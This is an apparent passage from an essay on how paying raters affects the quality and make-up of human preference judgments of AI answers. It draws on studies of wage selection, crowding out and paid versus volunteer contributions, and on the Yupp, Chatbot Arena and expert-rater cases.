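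Records of real choices also show some sorting by pay. CloudResearch describes an analysis of nearly five million Mechanical Turk tasks from 2016 and 2017, in which the tasks women chose advertised 5% lower pay than those men chose. The analysts suggest that women's lower reservation wages partly explain this. A 5% gap would probably not change the make-up of a pool much, but the traits that matter for judging AI answers, such as patience with long text, are usually harder to record than sex.

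Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated a wage's effect on who accepts it from its effect on how they work. Data-entry workers chose between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage that varied at random from person to person. After they had chosen but before they started, Herbst raised some hourly workers' pay to the highest rate anyone had been offered. Some workers who had accepted low offers were then earning the same wage as those who had accepted high ones, so any average difference in output between the two groups comes from who they are.

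A 10% higher offer attracted an additional worker who was more productive, by 1.9% of average output, and raised the hourly group's average productivity by about 1%. Hourly pay itself lowered output by 8.7% of the average. If this pattern held however high the wage rose, an employer would have to pay about 2.4 times the original wage to attract workers productive enough to offset that loss.

The sorting remained after Herbst accounted for demographics and work experience. This makes weighting less likely to correct for it, because weighting relies on characteristics the buyer can see. However, the study measured productivity, and better typists don't necessarily have different preferences.

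A buyer can check for the problem by offering the same comparison at randomly chosen fees. *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments* describes the same idea for laboratory studies, where varying the payment can in principle help researchers control for selection bias if more people take part when it rises. In the example, the short answer's share would rise from 40% at $6 to 51% at $30, and the buyer would need about 300 raters at each fee to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A result that stayed the same at every fee would be somewhat reassuring, but it would still leave out the people who refuse every offer.

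### When money weakens other motives

Pay may also change why people take part. Psychologists and economists use the term crowding out for the claim that payment weakens the wish to do a task well for its own sake.

The best-known evidence comes from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They gave Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test. All the students received a fee for coming, and some also earned money for each correct answer. Those with no extra pay got about 28 right. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per answer, a few US cents, got about 23. At one shekel per answer the average was about 35, and at three shekels it was about 34.

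In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised a sum equal to 1% of their collections, paid by the researchers, averaged about 154, and those promised 10% averaged about 219. In both experiments, people offered a small reward did worse than those offered none. A larger reward improved the test scores, but collectors offered one still raised less than unpaid collectors.

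These students were already taking part when they learned what they would earn, so the results concern effort. Money can also put people off taking part. In an experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked Swedish students to take a health examination to become blood donors. About 52% of the women agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered a small payment, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Payment had no clear effect on the men. A buyer who offers a few dollars for judgments of condolence letters might lose some of the bereaved people who would have helped for nothing, and theirs may be the judgments the buyer most wants.

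Crowding out doesn't always happen. In Fest and colleagues' typing experiment, a one-cent piece rate slightly increased output, although Gneezy and Rustichini's result might suggest it would fall. But the typists, unlike most of Gneezy and Rustichini's test-takers and charity collectors, were already working for money. In a 2011 review, Gneezy, Stephan Meier and Pedro Rey-Biel concluded that the effect of incentives depends on their size and design, and on how they interact with people's other motives. In 2014, Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined 183 studies and found that intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task itself, better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Much of that evidence is correlational, and people may enjoy tasks because they are good at them.

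Payment is more likely to crowd out enjoyment for someone who is happily correcting a chatbot's mistakes about a favourite composer than for a contractor comparing a fortieth pair of insurance summaries. The contractor probably has little enjoyment left to lose.

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, varied both the pay and the stated purpose of a task. Mechanical Turk workers looked for malaria parasites in pictures of blood samples and received nothing, 3 cents or 10 cents per picture. The researchers told some workers that the task was for a non-profit health organisation and others that it was for a company. Higher pay attracted more work without making it more accurate, while the charitable purpose improved accuracy. The researchers report that the two kinds of motive reinforced each other. If payment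 had crowded out the wish to help, the purpose should have mattered less once money was involved.

Workers could leave after seeing the offer, so part of the gain in accuracy may have come from who stayed. Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same workforce, because Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026. The result also depends on people finding the purpose of the work worthwhile. A buyer can truthfully tell raters that their work will make drug advice safer, but would find it harder to motivate them with the goal of improving a chatbot's tone in marketing emails.

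*More than fun and money*, a survey of 431 Mechanical Turk workers, found that pay and other external rewards strongly affected how much time people spent on the platform, but that enjoyment mattered more to many of them.

### Volunteers who already know the answer

*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) compares paid and unpaid edits to Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. The researchers recruited 115 American workers on Prolific to add missing professors. They then checked by hand about 340 edits from these workers and about 340 that ordinary visitors made in the same six weeks.

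| Information edited | Unpaid visitors correct | Paid workers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's university | 98% | 98% |
| Professor's name | 98% | 94% |
| Where they took their bachelor's degree | 87% | 78% |
| Where they took their doctorate | 98% | 79% |
| Research subfield | 96% | 63% |
| Year they joined the university | 94% | 50% |

The unpaid edits were 1.9 times as accurate as the paid ones on the joining year, which is hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate on the subfield, which requires some knowledge of computer science. Paid and unpaid edits were equally accurate on the university, but the researchers had told the paid workers which university to look at.

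Paid editors may be less accurate because payment attracts different people, rather than because it makes people careless. Suppose people who already know a professor get the joining year right 94% of the time, and strangers get it right 50% of the time. If acquaintances edit for nothing and strangers edit only for pay, the whole gap appears even if money doesn't change how anyone works.

Several details fit this explanation. Drafty had 2,723 active unpaid visitors, and judging by the number of edits, at least three-quarters of them changed nothing. Those who made changes could choose a professor they knew about, while the paid workers had to find one at an assigned university. Among survey respondents, unpaid visitors rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5, and the paid groups rated theirs between 2.4 and 2.9. Some paid workers confused artificial intelligence with machine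 learning, a mistake that more effort might not have prevented.

Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference between paid workers and volunteers. Some paid workers submitted professors who did not exist or left half of a profile blank, and the researchers found no such vandalism or laziness among the volunteers. Paid workers also often entered the wrong year from a professor's web page, a mistake they could have fixed with a few more minutes of reading. The two groups' contributions differed less in size than it might seem because, judging by the counts, many of the unpaid edits probably also came from adding complete new profiles.

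Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that selection may explain why the two groups had different motives, since the paid workers could only find the task through an offer of money. To measure the effect of the money itself, they would have to offer it to a random sample of Drafty's usual visitors and see whether their edits got worse.

Different pay rates also seem to have attracted different workers. Those paid $8, $12 and $16 an hour made edits that were 79%, 76% and 73% accurate respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who answered the survey, half of the $16 group used such earnings for at least some of their bills, compared with 18% of the $8 group. The $8 group was more drawn to tasks that might help strangers, and the researchers suggest that people who choose lower-paid tasks may be more altruistic. Herbst found the opposite pattern, with higher pay attracting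 better workers. This may be because good typists have other job offers, while knowing where a professor studied earns people little elsewhere.

### Yupp

Most chatbot users have a question and want an answer, and are not contractors or volunteers in any serious sense. In June 2025 Yupp, a Californian start-up with $33 million from investors, began paying such people for their preferences. A user typed a question, saw answers from two AI models side by side, chose the better one and gave reasons. Yupp sold the resulting data to AI developers.

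Yupp's users spent credits on questions and earned them back by giving feedback. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), the company said that better feedback would earn more credits. On most questions, however, Yupp would have had no answer key for judging which feedback was better.

In *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide describes trying a chatbot that pays users for feedback. Each round of feedback earned a digital scratch card, usually worth between 0 and 250 credits, and 1,000 credits were worth a dollar. Users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. Caswell noticed that ticking more feedback options earned more credits, but she found the amounts otherwise so random that two equally useful contributions might earn very different sums.

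This kind of randomness weakens any reward for quality. Suppose careless feedback earns anything from 0 to 200 credits and careful feedback anything from 50 to 250, with every amount equally likely. Careful feedback earns 50 credits more on average, but careless feedback still earns more 28% of the time, so a user needs many cards to notice the difference. Those 50 credits are also worth only 5 cents, so if being careful takes ten minutes of checking, the checking pays 30 cents an hour.

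Caswell made $6 in about half an hour but estimated that typical earnings were $1 to $5 an hour. At 250 credits a card, earning $6 takes at least 24 cards, or one every 75 seconds, not counting the cost of the questions. Unless a welcome bonus or some cards that paid unusually well accounted for part of the $6, this pace left little time to read two answers, let alone check them.

The rewards could also influence what people asked. Caswell advised readers that coding, image generation and logic puzzles tended to earn more. Someone who follows that advice may give an honest opinion on an answer they had no use for, and a developer who buys that opinion learns about questions people chose in order to earn credits.

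University of Waterloo's *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025) mentions an early finding that users strongly preferred fast models. Perhaps everyone does, but people who earn a scratch card for each comparison have an extra reason to like a model that finishes quickly, because they can start the next comparison sooner. A developer who wanted to know how much ordinary users care about speed would need votes from people who aren't paid per comparison.

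More than 1.3 million people signed up for Yupp and they supplied millions of preferences a month, according to Nico in *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter about failed start-ups. On 31 March 2026, less than a year after its launch, Yupp announced that it was closing. Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that its founder and chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, said it lacked a strong enough product-market fit. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Gupta wrote that it was better to admit early what wasn't working, and that the company would return its remaining money to investors.

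Nico reports that the founders also blamed a shift from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools and memory. Comparing two answers side by side is less useful when people want a task done. The newsletter's own explanation is that AI developers were moving their spending from ordinary users' opinions to data from specialists.

All these reasons concern demand, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the judgments were any good. Several AI developers paid for the data, which suggests they found some use for it, but buyers can later be disappointed by data they paid for. The sign-ups don't establish quality either. Gupta said at the launch that one user's feedback might be unreliable but that data from millions would give powerful signals. However, more data doesn't correct a shared liking for the better-looking answer, or a difference between people who want scratch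 cards and people who don't.

The case shows that very small payments can attract many people, though free access to expensive models must have been part of the appeal. A full card was worth 25 cents, an eighth of the lowest price *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for a human comparison.

### Free votes and expensive experts

In 2023, two years before Yupp, researchers connected with the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. They get free use of the models but no money, so they gain nothing by hurrying through comparisons.

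*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the first 240,000 votes, from about 90,000 people. To check the votes, experts judged a sample of the same comparisons, with time to look things up. The experts agreed with the visitors in 72% to 83% of cases and with one another in 79% to 90%. Unpaid visitors therefore agreed with experts nearly as often as other experts did, on the questions that visitors happened to ask. The gap could be much wider on questions like the ibuprofen one, where the better-looking answer is wrong.

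Unpaid voters are still swayed by appearance. In August 2024 the site's operators reported that longer and more elaborately formatted answers won more votes, and they began publishing rankings adjusted for length and formatting. Visitors choose their own questions, and the site's creators expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Such people ask more about programming than typical chatbot users do, and probably less about medicines or bereavement.

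At the other end of the market, AI developers increasingly rely on people with doctorates and other specialists, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Nico. AITraining.jobs found rates for them as high as $300 an hour. Good evidence supports hiring specialists when a question has a right answer that few people know. On GPQA, for example, they did far better than skilled outsiders.

Paying experts changes whose preferences the buyer gets, and experts have reservation wages too. A lawyer who bills clients $400 an hour is unlikely to rate AI answers for $100, except out of curiosity or through a pro bono programme like the ones in *JudgmentBench*. Those who accept may have fewer clients or be between jobs, and specialists who fear that AI will replace them may refuse at any price. This selection need not make participants worse at spotting a drug interaction, but it could affect how cautious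 they think an AI's legal advice should be, or when they think it should send someone to a professional.

Experts can also be the wrong people to ask. A pharmacist can tell the buyer which ibuprofen answer is safer. But if both answers contain the warning and differ only in wording, the useful judgment comes from a patient with high blood pressure who might not know what "renal impairment" means. A platform that recruits pharmacists at $100 an hour will have few such patients.
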